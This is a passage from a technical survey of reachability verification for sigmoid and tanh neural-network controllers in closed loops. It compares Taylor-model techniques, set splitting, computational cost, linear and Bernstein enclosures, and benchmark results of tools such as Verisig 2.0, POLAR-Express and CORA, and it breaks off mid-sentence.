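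*Verisig 2.0* reached a verdict on 16 of 17 controllers, compared with 11 for the earlier version. The tests compare complete tools, so they do not separate the effect of preconditioning from that of shrink wrapping. The one failure was a small tanh network with two layers of 20 neurons, so network size alone does not determine whether a proof succeeds. But size does matter, because on Mountain Car the remainder grew much faster with a larger network. Ivanov and colleagues caution that this growth also depends on the size and shape of the true reachable sets.

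Box shrink wrapping gets worse as the number of variables rises. Le and colleagues had this problem with their gradient-descent controllers, where every planned command is a state variable. Their planar quadcopter has six physical variables and eight planned commands, and each of its 50 control steps contains five gradient steps. Le and colleagues therefore wrap the physical variables and the commands separately. For the commands, they keep the polynomial unchanged and convert only the remainder into a new variable z, so 0.1u ± 0.0013 would become 0.1u + 0.0013z.

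This keeps the link to u, but each wrap adds another set of variables. To keep them from accumulating, Le and colleagues move every term containing the old variables back into the remainder before wrapping again.

### Symbolic remainders

A tool can store an error interval together with the matrix that acts on it, instead of turning the interval into a polynomial variable. Wang and colleagues use such symbolic remainders in POLAR-Express.

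Let I₁ be the remainder of the network's inputs, W₁ the first layer's weight matrix, and D₁ the diagonal matrix of the slopes in the layer's activation polynomials. The linear part of the layer turns I₁ into D₁W₁I₁. Ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic would put a box around this set before the next layer. POLAR-Express keeps the matrix and the interval apart, and after the second layer the error is

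D₂W₂D₁W₁I₁.

The tool multiplies the matrices together and applies the product to I₁ once, at the end. Each layer also creates a new error interval, which the tool stores and carries forward in the same way.

Multiplying the matrices together before bounding the error can give a tighter bound. Take two layers whose weight matrices both have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), with slopes of 1/4 and input errors of ±r. Bounding the error layer by layer gives ±2r for the first pre-activations, ±r/2 for the first outputs, ±r for the second pre-activations and ±r/4 for the final outputs. But the product of the two weight matrices and the two diagonal slope matrices is 1/8 times the identity, so the final error is only ±r/8. For the rotating square, the product of eight 45-degree rotations is the identity, so multiplying them first removes the wrapping completely.

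After each layer, the tool must update the matrix of every stored interval, so its running time grows quadratically rather than linearly with the number of layers.

The method also treats only the linear part of each activation polynomial symbolically. Quadratic and higher terms still go through interval arithmetic, so wrapping remains where the sigmoids curve strongly across their intervals. After the network's last layer, the algorithm replaces all the stored intervals with one ordinary box, so an error in the plant's state can't cancel against the same error in the command. Symbolic remainders inside the network would not reduce the error growth in the one-variable loop, because all of it comes from that missed cancellation.

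POLAR-Express proved the property of the small tanh network on which *Verisig 2.0* had failed. It also succeeded on a spacecraft docking problem, an attitude controller and a quadrotor with 12 state variables, while *Verisig 2.0* returned "unknown" for all three. Symbolic remainders are probably not the only reason for the difference, because POLAR-Express also chooses between two kinds of polynomial for each activation.

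Le and colleagues tested shrink wrapping and symbolic remainders by leaving out each in turn. For a cart balancing a pole, leaving out either made the enclosure diverge after the cart reversed direction. The quadcopter's enclosure stayed fairly tight without symbolic remainders. But both tests started from tiny sets, with the quadcopter's position varying by only ±0.00001 and the cart's by 0.0001 in total.

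### The ceiling set by the representation

A better polynomial for the sigmoid reduces the error added at each step but does not change how earlier errors propagate. Xie and Alanwar found that this propagation can become the limiting factor. Their tool stores the remainders as an axis-aligned box and builds a new box at every step. In a loop whose damping depends on a sigmoid gate, Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials of order 8 and above failed at about the same size of starting set.

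The computed sets grew explosively once the box carried from step to step reached a width of about 1. Simulations showed that the system itself did not cause this growth, since the true reachable sets never became wider than about 1 and eventually shrank to a point.

The ceiling already matters at order 4. Chebyshev polynomials can make the error bound for a single activation up to 16 times smaller at that order, but the largest starting set the tool could handle grew by only 7 to 22 percent on the pendulum, rational-damping and sigmoid-gate systems. Xie and Alanwar conclude that lifting the ceiling requires passing a matrix from step to step along with the box, as in the QR method, and leave this to future work.

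They did try rotation on a different problem, analysing networks without a plant. Each layer of 200 tanh neurons added about 200 generators to the polynomial zonotope, one for each neuron's remainder. To save memory, the tool replaced the smallest generators with a box enclosing them. Using rotated axes for this box brought no gain on well-trained networks, and on an overtrained one it left up to 14 percentage points more of the input plane without a proof.

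Rotating the boxes failed to help because each new generator describes the error of a single neuron and so points along a single axis. An axis-aligned box encloses a set of such generators exactly, and any rotated box must be larger. The tool also multiplies its generators by the weight matrices exactly, so there is no repeated boxing between layers for a rotation to prevent. Repeated boxing does occur in the closed loop, so the failed experiment is not evidence against trying a QR method there.

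### Splitting the starting set

A verifier can also reduce the error by cutting the starting set into pieces and analysing each one separately. The property holds for the whole set if the pieces cover the set and the property holds for each piece. Halving the width of a sigmoid's input interval divides its truncation error by about 2ᵏ⁺¹ at order k, and may bring the loop below the threshold at which errors grow without bound.

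In their 2020 article, Ivanov and colleagues had to split the starting set in all four of their benchmarks, and they did it by hand:

| System | Pieces | How they divided the starting set |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 11 | By position, in widths from 0.005 to 0.03 |
| Quadrotor | 16 | A 4 × 4 grid over two position variables |
| Adaptive cruise control | 20 | By the lead car's position, in steps of 1 |
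| Racing car | 40 | By position across the hallway, in steps of 5 mm |

The printed list of Mountain Car pieces omits the interval from −0.415 to −0.41. This may be a typo, but if the list is correct as printed, the proof does not cover starting positions in that gap.

The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables that need splitting. For the quadrotor, cutting two variables into four parts each gives 16 pieces, and cutting all six that way would give 4,096. Halving every variable of a 12-dimensional system also gives 4,096 pieces, and halving them all again gives almost 17 million.

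It is therefore better to split only the variables that cause most of the error. In the cruise control benchmark, uncertainty about the car's velocity inflated the computed sets far more than uncertainty about the lead car's position, although the true sets hardly changed. Ivanov and colleagues thought this might help find better ways to divide the set than the uniform cuts they had used.

Xie and Alanwar tested an automatic rule that cuts a failed piece in half along its widest dimension. On an oscillator with two state variables, with starting sets of size 10.1, 12.2 and 14.2 on their scale, Taylor polynomials needed 2, 3 and 4 pieces, while Chebyshev polynomials needed 1, 2 and 3. A proof with two pieces takes three runs, because the failed run on the larger piece also takes time. In the worst case, when every direction needs a cut, each round multiplies the number of pieces by 2ⁿ for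 n variables. The counts in this test are low, but with only two variables it hardly shows that exponential growth.

Splitting helped less on a classifier with three hidden layers. With boxes of half-width 0.12 around each input, a single run per box left 24.7 percent of the input plane without a proof. Splitting each box in two reduced this to 22.1 percent, and splitting it in four reduced it to 20.8 percent.

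The widest dimension may have little influence on the controller, so some methods don't choose cuts by width alone. ReluVal, an older tool for ReLU networks, multiplies each input's width by the network's gradient and cuts the input with the largest product. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) instead uses a few simulations of the closed loop to estimate which cut would make the controller's actions differ most between the two halves. A poor estimate can waste a cut but can't make the proof unsound, because the verifier still has to analyse both halves.

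A verifier can also split the pre-activation range of a single neuron. For ReLU, the obvious place to cut is zero, since the function is linear on each side, but a sigmoid has no such point. The method in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) searches for the cut that gives the tightest bounds. The search includes the ends of the range, where a cut has no effect, so the result is never looser than without splitting.

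In a closed loop, the enclosure may stay tight for many steps and become too loose only near the end. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) splits the state at whichever time step needs it. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, represents all the time steps as one large computation. It can split the starting set, a later state or a neuron's pre-activation range, and each subproblem covers the trajectories that satisfy its constraints. CLIPPER uses linear bounds, which can incorporate these constraints directly. A Taylor-model tool would first have to convert a condition on a later state into a restriction on the starting variables. Hybrid-system tools already do something similar when they intersect a reachable set with the condition for a mode change.

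### Training networks that are easier to enclose

The designer of a controller can also tighten its enclosures before verification begins. In the simplified model of runaway growth, smaller weights reduce both the gain G and the half-widths, but ordinary training does not specifically favor them.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) runs the verifier at each training iteration to bound the reachable sets over a fixed number of steps, and the training loss penalises their volume. Without this penalty, simulated states often seemed to settle safely around the goal, but the bounds were too loose to prove it. In one test, an affine controller steered a vehicle around obstacles in every simulation, yet its computed sets overlapped an obstacle. A neural network trained with the same method had sets tight enough to clear the obstacles.

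For robots that act on camera images, *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) trains the last part of the controller to imitate demonstrations, with a penalty when the computed set of actions becomes too wide. It also makes this part a small network, so a set has only a few layers in which to grow.

Both methods penalise the width of enclosures other than Taylor models, so the gains may not fully carry over to Taylor models. Still, a network that keeps these enclosures narrow should also tend to have small Taylor remainders, since narrow pre-activation intervals and weak amplification help both. The penalty competes with the controller's main task, because a controller that barely reacts to its inputs is easy to enclose but may steer badly.

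## What higher order and larger networks cost

Preconditioning, symbolic remainders and splitting all tighten an enclosure but require more computation. How much a verifier can use them depends mainly on the size of its polynomials, which grow quickly with the order and the number of variables.

### Counting the terms

A polynomial of order k in n variables can have one term for each combination of powers that add up to at most k. Choosing a combination is like sharing k identical tokens among n + 1 boxes, one for each variable and one for unused tokens. The number of ways to do this is

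C(n + k, k) = (n + k)!/(n!·k!).

For two variables and order 2, this gives the six terms 1, x, y, x², xy and y².

| Variables n | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 4 | Order 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 45 |
| 6 | 7 | 28 | 210 | 3,003 |
| 12 | 13 | 91 | 1,820 | 125,970 |
| 21 | 22 | 253 | 12,650 | 4,292,145 |

Going from order 4 to order 8 triples the number of terms with two variables, but multiplies it by 69 with twelve.

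Here n is the number of variables that describe the starting set, which may be far smaller than the number of network inputs. The network in Ivanov and colleagues' racing car takes 21 distance readings from a laser scanner. All 21 depend on the same four variables (two position coordinates, speed and direction), so a fourth-order Taylor model of a reading needs at most 70 terms. If the verifier treated the readings as independent variables, it would need up to 12,650 terms and would also ignore how the readings depend on each other.

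A layer of N neurons that receives the outputs of N others has N² weights. Each weight multiplies a polynomial with T terms, so computing the weighted sums takes N²·T multiplications.

Evaluating a sigmoid's polynomial of order k takes k − 1 products of Taylor models. If each polynomial has T terms, a full product pairs every term of one with every term of the other, for T² pairs. Only C(2n + k, k) of these have a combined degree of k or less, because a pair of terms in n variables corresponds to a single term in 2n variables. With six variables and order 4, that is 1,820 pairs out of 44,100. The rest go into the remainder, so the verifier can bound them in groups without multiplying out each pair.

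With this shortcut, a layer of 64 neurons takes about 860,000 multiplications for the weighted sums and 350,000 for the sigmoids, again with six variables and order 4. For 1,000 neurons, the figures are 210 million and 5.5 million. The weighted sums account for most of the multiplications in wide layers, so the amount of computation grows roughly with the square of the width. It grows only in proportion to the number of layers, control steps and pieces of the starting set.

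Enclosing the plant's motion between two commands also adds computation, because time acts as one more variable. For a six-variable plant at order 4, this raises the maximum number of terms from 210 to 330.

### Why low orders are usual

The benefit of a higher order is often small. In the single-neuron example, going from order 2 to order 4 reduced the remainder by less than a fifth, because most of the remainder came from the sensor. The same change multiplies the number of terms by 2.5 with two variables and by 20 with twelve. With twelve variables, the verifier could instead keep order 2 and analyse about 20 pieces of the starting set in the same time.

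A higher order is more worthwhile when there are few variables and the pre-activation intervals are moderately wide but still well inside the radius of convergence. Truncation then causes much of the error, and the extra terms take little computation.

### What can run in parallel

Neurons in the same layer do not depend on one another, so a verifier can process each on a separate processor core. Each layer depends on the previous layer's output, and each control step depends on the state from the previous step, so the verifier has to process layers and steps in order. More cores therefore help most with wide networks and do little to speed up runs with many control steps. If the starting set is split, the pieces are independent, and separate machines can analyse them at the same time.

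### From integration to Taylor models

In their 2020 article, Ivanov and colleagues ran both versions of Verisig on the same pieces of the starting sets. One version integrates each sigmoid, and the other uses a Taylor model of it.

| System | Plant variables | Hidden layers | Time per piece, integration | Time per piece, Taylor models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 | 2 × 16 sigmoid | over 10 minutes | about half a minute |
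| Quadrotor | 6 | 2 × 20 tanh | longer for every piece | shorter, by a smaller factor than elsewhere |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3 × 20 tanh | over 9 hours | about 25 minutes |
| Racing car | 4 | 2 × 64 tanh | over a day for some pieces | under an hour |

The Mountain Car times apply to most of the pieces. The cruise controller had to keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front braked. The racing car had to take a right-angle turn within 7 seconds while staying at least 0.3 metres from any wall. The quadrotor had to stay within 0.32 metres of a planned path.

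These times are for single pieces. For all 20 pieces of the cruise control problem, they add up to about 8 hours with Taylor models and more than a week with integration.

The quadrotor gained less because analysing the plant took up more of its running time, and both versions do this analysis in the same way. Its network also chooses one of eight fixed commands instead of computing a continuous one. If the computed set contains states that lead to different commands, the verifier must follow each command separately, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

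In Mountain Car, the last two pieces of the starting set took much longer than the others because the car may or may not hit the left edge of the track. The racing car has a similar problem when a laser beam could hit either of two walls. Pieces of the same starting set can therefore need very different amounts of time, even with the same network and order.

### Depth and width

Ivanov and colleagues measured the effect of network size by training Mountain Car controllers and timing the analysis for starting positions between −0.5 and −0.48. One set of networks had 2 to 10 layers of 16, 32, 64 or 128 neurons each. Another set had two layers of 100 to 1,000 neurons each.

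Running time grew linearly with the number of layers and faster than linearly with layer width, as expected from the operation counts. Memory use also rose substantially, since a network with 1,000 neurons per layer has more than a million parameters.

A wider starting set hardly changed the running time, because the verifier performs much the same operations whatever the width of the intervals. An enclosure too loose to be useful therefore takes about as long to compute as a tight one. The remainder grew with the starting set but stayed well below the remainder from integration.

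These tests covered the network without the plant. They show that a verifier can enclose the output of a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, but not that it can do so for 100 control steps and keep the enclosure tight. Mountain Car also has only two state variables. With six, each fourth-order polynomial could have 14 times as many terms.

### Verisig 2.0

Ivanov and colleagues timed *Verisig 2.0* on 10 systems with 17 controllers, using one core and then 40 cores, and compared it with the earlier Verisig and two other tools.

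The largest speedup over the earlier version was a factor of 21, on B5, a system with three state variables and a controller with three layers of 100 sigmoid neurons. The earlier version took 1,063 seconds, and Verisig 2.0 took 51 seconds on 40 cores. On one core, Verisig 2.0 took 196 seconds, so the better algorithm accounts for a factor of about 5 and parallel computing for the rest.

For the racing car, most of the gain came from the algorithm, which cut the time from 52,021 seconds (more than 14 hours) to 3,654 seconds on one core. Using 40 cores saved only another 7 percent. The extra cores helped more with a Mountain Car controller that had two layers of 200 neurons, but the speed-up was still only about 3.5, from 4,311 seconds to 1,241. On the original Mountain Car controller, with two layers of 16 neurons, the earlier version took 33 seconds and the newer one 48, because the network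 is so small that computing the plant's behavior takes most of the time.

The factor of 268 comes from a comparison with ReachNN*, a tool that samples the network at many points and fits a polynomial to the whole network. With a sigmoid controller on TORA, the cart on a spring, ReachNN* took 13,402 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 50. TORA has four state variables, and the number of samples needed to cover a set grows rapidly with its dimension.

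Sampling has an advantage when a large network has few inputs, because the tool does not have to carry polynomials through every layer. On B5 with the sigmoid controller, ReachNN*, which uses sampling, took 31 seconds and was faster than Verisig 2.0 running on 40 cores. ReachNN* could not reach a verdict on the tanh controller of the same size.

None of the tools could verify B2's small tanh controller, although B2 has only two state variables. This was Verisig 2.0's only failure. The starting set was 0.2 wide in each variable. Every enclosure became too loose within a few seconds or minutes of computation, so more computing power alone would not have helped.

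### POLAR-Express and six other tools

POLAR-Express verified that B2 controller in 1.8 seconds. In the same study, Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with Verisig 2.0, NNV, JuliaReach, CORA, RINO, and a combination of the network verifier α,β-CROWN with Flow*. They used 12 systems, six with four controllers each and six with one, and ran everything on a six-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Where possible, they tuned the tools to produce sets of similar size before comparing running times.

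POLAR-Express was the only tool that reached a verdict in every case. The table gives times in seconds for some of the sigmoid and tanh controllers. POLAR-Express used 12 threads.

| System | Plant variables | Hidden layers | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 3 × 20 sigmoid | 0.5 | 24 | 2.7 | 20 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 3 × 20 tanh | 2.8 | 1,980 | 3.7 | unknown |
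| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 sigmoid | 8.6 | unknown | 1.9 | 20 |
| Spacecraft docking | 5 | 2 × 64 tanh | 46 | unknown | 34 | 37 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 sigmoid | 529 | failed | unsound | unknown |

POLAR-Express was about 700 times faster than Verisig 2.0 on cruise control. It took 13 seconds on the six-variable quadrotor from the 2020 article, compared with 961 seconds for Verisig 2.0. On the 12-variable quadrotor, Verisig 2.0 spent almost five hours on the first control step before it failed.

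The comparison with CORA is much closer. CORA, which represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, was faster than POLAR-Express on attitude control and docking. This goes against the paper's claim that POLAR-Express outperforms all existing tools. On the 12-variable quadrotor, however, CORA's computed sets did not contain the simulated trajectories, so its result could not count as a proof. Its results for B5 also differed from those of the other tools.

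JuliaReach took roughly 17 to 20 seconds on most of the small problems, but these times are a poor measure of its algorithm's speed. Memory allocation took up most of that time, and Wang and colleagues timed the first run. By default, JuliaReach reports the time of a second run, after a warm-up.

Multithreading helped POLAR-Express mainly on the 12-variable quadrotor, where it cut the time spent on the network from 809 seconds to 317. The plant still took about 200 seconds. On B5, 12 threads were slightly slower than one, because starting and coordinating them took more time than running in parallel saved.

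Wang and colleagues conclude that current methods still scale poorly to many dimensions, and they name the number of state variables, the length of a control step and the number of steps as the main obstacles. During a longer step, the plant's dynamics distort the reachable set more before the next command, so representing the set takes a more complicated polynomial even if the number of steps stays the same.

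### The tools in competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, and one of its categories covers neural network controllers. The organisers want to survey the tools, not rank them. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 results of CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV on 12 benchmarks in this category. All the tools ran on the same hardware.

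Neither Verisig nor POLAR-Express took part. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both use Taylor models for the plant, but CROWN-Reach encloses the network with linear bounds and JuliaReach with zonotopes. CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, is closest to the method of Ivanov and colleagues.

CORA attempted 23 problems, counting different controllers and starting conditions separately. It proved 14 properties, disproved 7 and left 2 undecided. It took 6.0 seconds for TORA with the sigmoid controller, 3.4 for attitude control and 30 for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, whose controller had three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. The quadrotor's position and velocity could each start anywhere within ±0.4 in every direction, and the proof covered 50 control steps.

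CORA proved the cruise-control property in 3.1 seconds for the whole range of lead-car positions, which Ivanov and colleagues had split into 20 pieces in 2020. The competition also allowed a wider range of initial speeds. It used a different network, with five layers of 20 neurons, so the two results are only loosely comparable. Still, the drop from about 8 hours to 3 seconds is so large that the change of network alone probably doesn't explain it.

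The way a network was trained can affect verification time more than its size does. Two controllers for a navigation task had the same two layers of 64 ReLU neurons. CORA needed 423 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the controller with standard training, but only 2 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of inputs.

Progress between competitions has slowed. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report only slight speed gains over 2024, for CORA and NNV on some of the benchmarks. In 2026 the category again had 12 benchmarks and the same tools except NNV (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). Holzinger and Ladner judged the results of all four tools repeatable (*ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*).

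Some results are hard to compare between tools because the version of immrax in the 2025 competition let the network update its command continuously instead of holding it fixed between sensor readings. This is a different closed loop, and it led to different verdicts on the single pendulum and attitude control.

### Taylor models on a graphics processor

Graphics processors (GPUs) can do thousands of multiplications at once, but they work best on arrays whose size is fixed in advance. An ordinary Taylor model is a poor fit, because its list of terms changes with every operation. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, solve this by giving every Taylor model the same shape:

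c + Az + I.

Here c is a constant vector, z contains the n state variables and time, A is a matrix of coefficients, and I is the remainder. An optional extra matrix holds the products of time with each variable. All other terms of order 2 or higher go into the remainder. For 72 state variables, A has 5,256 entries, whereas full fourth-order polynomials would have about 97 million coefficients.

The tool, DiffReach, bounds the network with a linear method called CROWN instead of carrying these models through it layer by layer. Shen and Chou found that, when carried through layer by layer, linear models accumulate too much error and higher-order models take too much computation. They require CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so that the result is again a linear Taylor model.

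In the single-neuron example, the second-order Taylor model had a remainder of about ±0.00064. If the verifier uses a linear model instead, by moving the quadratic terms into the remainder, the remainder grows to about ±0.0078, 12 times as large. The upper bound on the output then rises to 0.5685, so the verifier can no longer prove that the output stays below 0.568.

In return, DiffReach is fast. On a single GPU, it took 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor with 12 state variables and 0.20 seconds for six coupled quadrotors with 72. The six-quadrotor test covered 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, with disturbances of 0.05 in the starting positions and velocities. The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulations. Simulations can only underestimate the true ranges, so the actual excess is smaller. The test appears to have included only the quadrotors' equations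 of motion and no neural controller, so it shows how the method scales with the plant rather than with a full closed loop.

The enclosures were looser for a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. After 100 steps of 0.01 seconds, the computed range for the position of the arm's tip was 1.8 times as wide as the simulated range in one direction and 2.0 times as wide in the other. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced these factors to about 1.5 and 1.4. This increased the computing time only from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds, because the GPU processes many pieces at once.

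The method performs worst on long runs. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, the median computed set was 1.9 times as large as the simulated one over the basic time horizon and 18.6 times as large over five times that horizon. The 18.6 figure excludes the 42 percent of runs whose computed sets became infinite. Splitting the quadrotor's three orientation angles, for eight pieces in total, reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24 percent.

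These results suit a robot that plans a short way ahead and then replans. Shen and Chou ran their planner on a real robot arm at about 10 plans per second. A proof that covers a whole manoeuvre needs tight sets over a longer time, and the higher-order terms that DiffReach drops may then be worth the extra computation.

### The size of problem within reach

Most published proofs for closed loops with sigmoid or tanh controllers involve networks with two or three hidden layers of 16 to 100 neurons each. The largest controller in the *Verisig 2.0* tests had two layers of 200 neurons and steered a plant with two state variables. Taylor models can bound the output of a single pass through a network with two layers of 1,000 neurons.

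The plants in these proofs have 2 to 12 state variables. DiffReach can handle much larger systems, but only with linear models, small disturbances and short horizons.

Most of the proofs cover between 10 and 150 control steps, usually a few seconds of motion. Wang and colleagues used 10 steps for TORA, 50 for cruise control, 120 for docking and 150 for Mountain Car.

All these figures depend on the width of the starting set. Wang and colleagues proved the docking property for a spacecraft whose two position coordinates each started within a range of 2 metres, with a known velocity. In the 2025 competition, the range was 36 metres for each coordinate, the velocity was also uncertain, and the network had two layers of 256 neurons. Although the proof had to cover only 40 steps and the simulated trajectories looked stable, CORA's sets grew out of control.

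The competition's cart-and-pole problem requires 10 seconds of control with a new command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 steps. CORA solved it in about four minutes, but only after its developers shrank the range of each of the four starting variables to 40 percent of its width. The proof therefore covers less than 3 percent of the volume of the original starting set.

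## Linear, Bernstein and Chebyshev enclosures compared with Taylor

A Taylor polynomial is most accurate at its expansion point and gets worse towards the ends of the interval. Other verifiers enclose the same sigmoid with straight lines, or with polynomials fitted to the whole interval. All of these enclosures are sound if they contain the curve. They differ in how tight they are, in how the verifier proves a bound on their error, and in whether the analysis preserves the link between each state and its command.

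### Piecewise-linear bounds in an integer program

Enough straight segments can follow a sigmoid closely. The verifier bounds the curve above and below on each piece of its input range, and a variable that must be 0 or 1 selects the piece that contains the pre-activation. Ivanov and colleagues built this kind of mixed-integer program to compare with their Taylor method and solved it with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. They used about 100 pieces per sigmoid, which gave an error of around 10⁻⁴.

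These two numbers are consistent. A segment joining two points of a curve a distance h apart differs from the curve by at most h²/8 times the largest second derivative, and the sigmoid's largest second derivative is 0.0962. An error of 10⁻⁴ therefore allows pieces about 0.09 long, and 100 of them cover a range of about 9. Within that range the error does not depend on the width of the pre-activation interval, so there is no width limit like the one the sigmoid's poles impose on Taylor polynomials. But the solver may have to search through combinations of pieces. With 100 pieces per neuron, two layers of 16 neurons need about 3,200 binary variables, and two layers of 128 need about 25,600.

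On Mountain Car controllers with a few small layers, the integer program was about as fast as the Taylor method. As the networks grew wider and deeper, it became slower than the Taylor method and eventually slower than even the original Verisig, which integrates every sigmoid. Ivanov and colleagues then enlarged the input set in nine steps, up to ±0.045 in position and ±0.009 in velocity. The two methods remained comparable with two layers of 16 neurons, but with two layers of 128, the integer program slowed sharply and its error grew well beyond the Taylor remainder.

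The two error figures measure slightly different things. The integer program's error is the difference between the computed output range and a range estimated by sampling. The Taylor method's error is only the remainder and leaves out any looseness in bounding the polynomial, so the comparison somewhat favours the Taylor method.

The cruise-control network was harder for the integer program. Most runs took more than an hour, Ivanov and colleagues stopped some after 24 hours, and the error in the finished runs was about ten times the Taylor remainder. They attribute part of this to giving the program the inputs as separate intervals, even though two of them, the car's own speed and its speed relative to the car in front, depend on each other. An integer program could have encoded that dependence, because both speeds are linear functions of the plant's state. It could not have encoded the dependence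 among the racing car's laser readings, which are nonlinear functions of position and direction.

### Tangents and chords

The useful enclosure of a sigmoid that takes the least computation has one line above the curve and one below. To the left of zero the sigmoid curves upwards, so a chord joining two of its points lies above it and every tangent lies below. To the right of zero it curves downwards, so chords lie below it and tangents above. If the interval contains zero, the upper line can pass through the curve's left endpoint and be tangent to the curve at a point to the right of zero, and the lower line can pass through the right endpoint and be tangent at a point to the left of zero. When the point of tangency would fall outside the interval, the chord between the endpoints replaces that line. All of these bounds follow from the sign of the second derivative, so there is no remainder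 to calculate.

On [−4, 4], the two lines touch the curve at about ±1.54 and have the same slope, so the enclosure is

σ(z) ∈ 0.5 + 0.145z ± 0.10.

The fourth-order Taylor polynomial has an error of 0.82 on the same interval. On [−1, 1], it has a smaller error than the lines, 0.0019 compared with ±0.0046. In the single-neuron example, with a half-width of 0.0914, the band between a chord and the tangent at the midpoint is about 0.0001 wide, three times the width of the second-order Taylor remainder.

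Linear bound propagation carries these lines through a network. CROWN, a widely used version, starts from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. To get an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its upper line if the weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, and repeating the step layer by layer gives a linear function of the network's inputs. Its maximum over a box is easy to find because the sign of each coefficient determines which end of that input's interval to use.

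This method preserves links between neurons. For z in [−4, 4], it bounds σ(z) + σ(−z) by 1 ± 0.2, whereas exact ranges give 0.04 to 1.96 and fourth-order Taylor models give 1 ± 1.6. It also consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, which suit graphics processors. Its weakness is that the lines discard all curvature. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) explains that the lines depend on the bounds for the intermediate layers, which become looser in later layers.

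### Branch and bound

Many tangents are valid for the same interval, and the best one depends on how the neuron's output affects later layers. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the tangents by gradient ascent to tighten the network's final bounds. Every candidate tangent is valid, so a poor choice loosens the bounds but keeps them sound.

If the bound is still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each separately. Cutting [−4, 4] at zero reduces the sigmoid's error from ±0.10 to ±0.07, and cutting both halves again reduces it to at most ±0.02. On narrow intervals, each halving divides the error of the linear bounds by about four and that of a second-order Taylor polynomial by about eight. However, the verifier can process many more cases in the same time with linear bounds.

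Henriksen and Lomuscio applied branch and bound to sigmoid and tanh networks in 2020, using a commercial linear-programming solver. GenBaB, a 2024 method, extends branch and bound to nonlinear functions in general and combines it with linear bound propagation. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN.

In July 2026, α,β-CROWN won the yearly competition for verifying networks without a plant. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams the year before. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a fast but unsound tool would do badly. NNV, which uses star sets, came fifth, and CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes for closed loops, came sixth. The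 score combines results from many kinds of network, so it is only indirect evidence about sigmoids.

### Star sets and the handover to the plant

Like a zonotope, a star set consists of the points c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ, but the coefficients a₁, …, aₘ must satisfy a list of linear inequalities instead of only having to lie between −1 and 1. For ReLU networks, a collection of star sets can represent the output exactly. For a sigmoid, the verifier can add a coefficient for the neuron's output and inequalities that keep that output between lines above and below the curve. The extra inequalities make star sets tighter than zonotopes, but finding the range of an output then requires solving linear programs.

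Ivanov and colleagues compared NNV with the Taylor version of Verisig on cruise control. They tuned the tools to similar running times, using time steps of 0.005 seconds for Verisig and 0.001 seconds for NNV. After 5 seconds, NNV's sets were more than three times as large as Verisig's when the lead car's starting position varied by 1 metre, and twice as large when it varied by 2 metres. Verisig was 50 to 100 percent slower, but no other settings they tried made NNV's sets much tighter. Both tools overestimated the true sets considerably by the end.

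NNV describes the network's output with star sets and then passes it to CORA, which analyses the plant using a different representation. Ivanov and colleagues think this repeated conversion introduces the extra error, so the star sets themselves may not be the main cause. Verisig instead keeps the state and the command in one set of Taylor models.

Linear bounds also depend on whether the network analysis passes on a range or a function. When Wang and colleagues combined α,β-CROWN with Flow*, they passed on only the range of each command, so the plant analysis had to pair every command in that range with every state. CROWN-Reach, which Sasaki and colleagues describe, passes on the linear functions and combines them with the Taylor models of the plant. It can therefore use linear bounds for the network and higher-order polynomials for the plant without losing the link between state and command.

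### Bernstein polynomials

A Bernstein polynomial needs only values of the function, not derivatives. For order k on [a, b], the verifier evaluates f at the k + 1 evenly spaced points a + i(b − a)/k and forms

p(x) = Σ f(a + i(b − a)/k) · C(k, i) · tⁱ · (1 − t)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, with t = (x − a)/(b − a).

The factors multiplying the function values are never negative and add up to 1, so p(x) is a weighted average of those values. It stays within the function's range, so it can't diverge as a Taylor polynomial can. The method also works for ReLU, which has no derivative at zero.

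Bernstein polynomials converge slowly because averaging flattens the curve. On [−4, 4], a fourth-order Bernstein polynomial has an error of 0.092, hardly better than the 0.10 of the two straight lines. For a smooth function, doubling the order only about halves the error.

To prove the error bound, a verifier can divide [a, b] into m equal cells and compute |p − f| at the centre of each. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of f, meaning that f never changes faster than L times the change in x. A Bernstein polynomial has the same Lipschitz constant as its function. No point is more than (b − a)/(2m) from the centre of its cell, so over that distance f and p can each change by at most L(b − a)/(2m). The error is therefore at most

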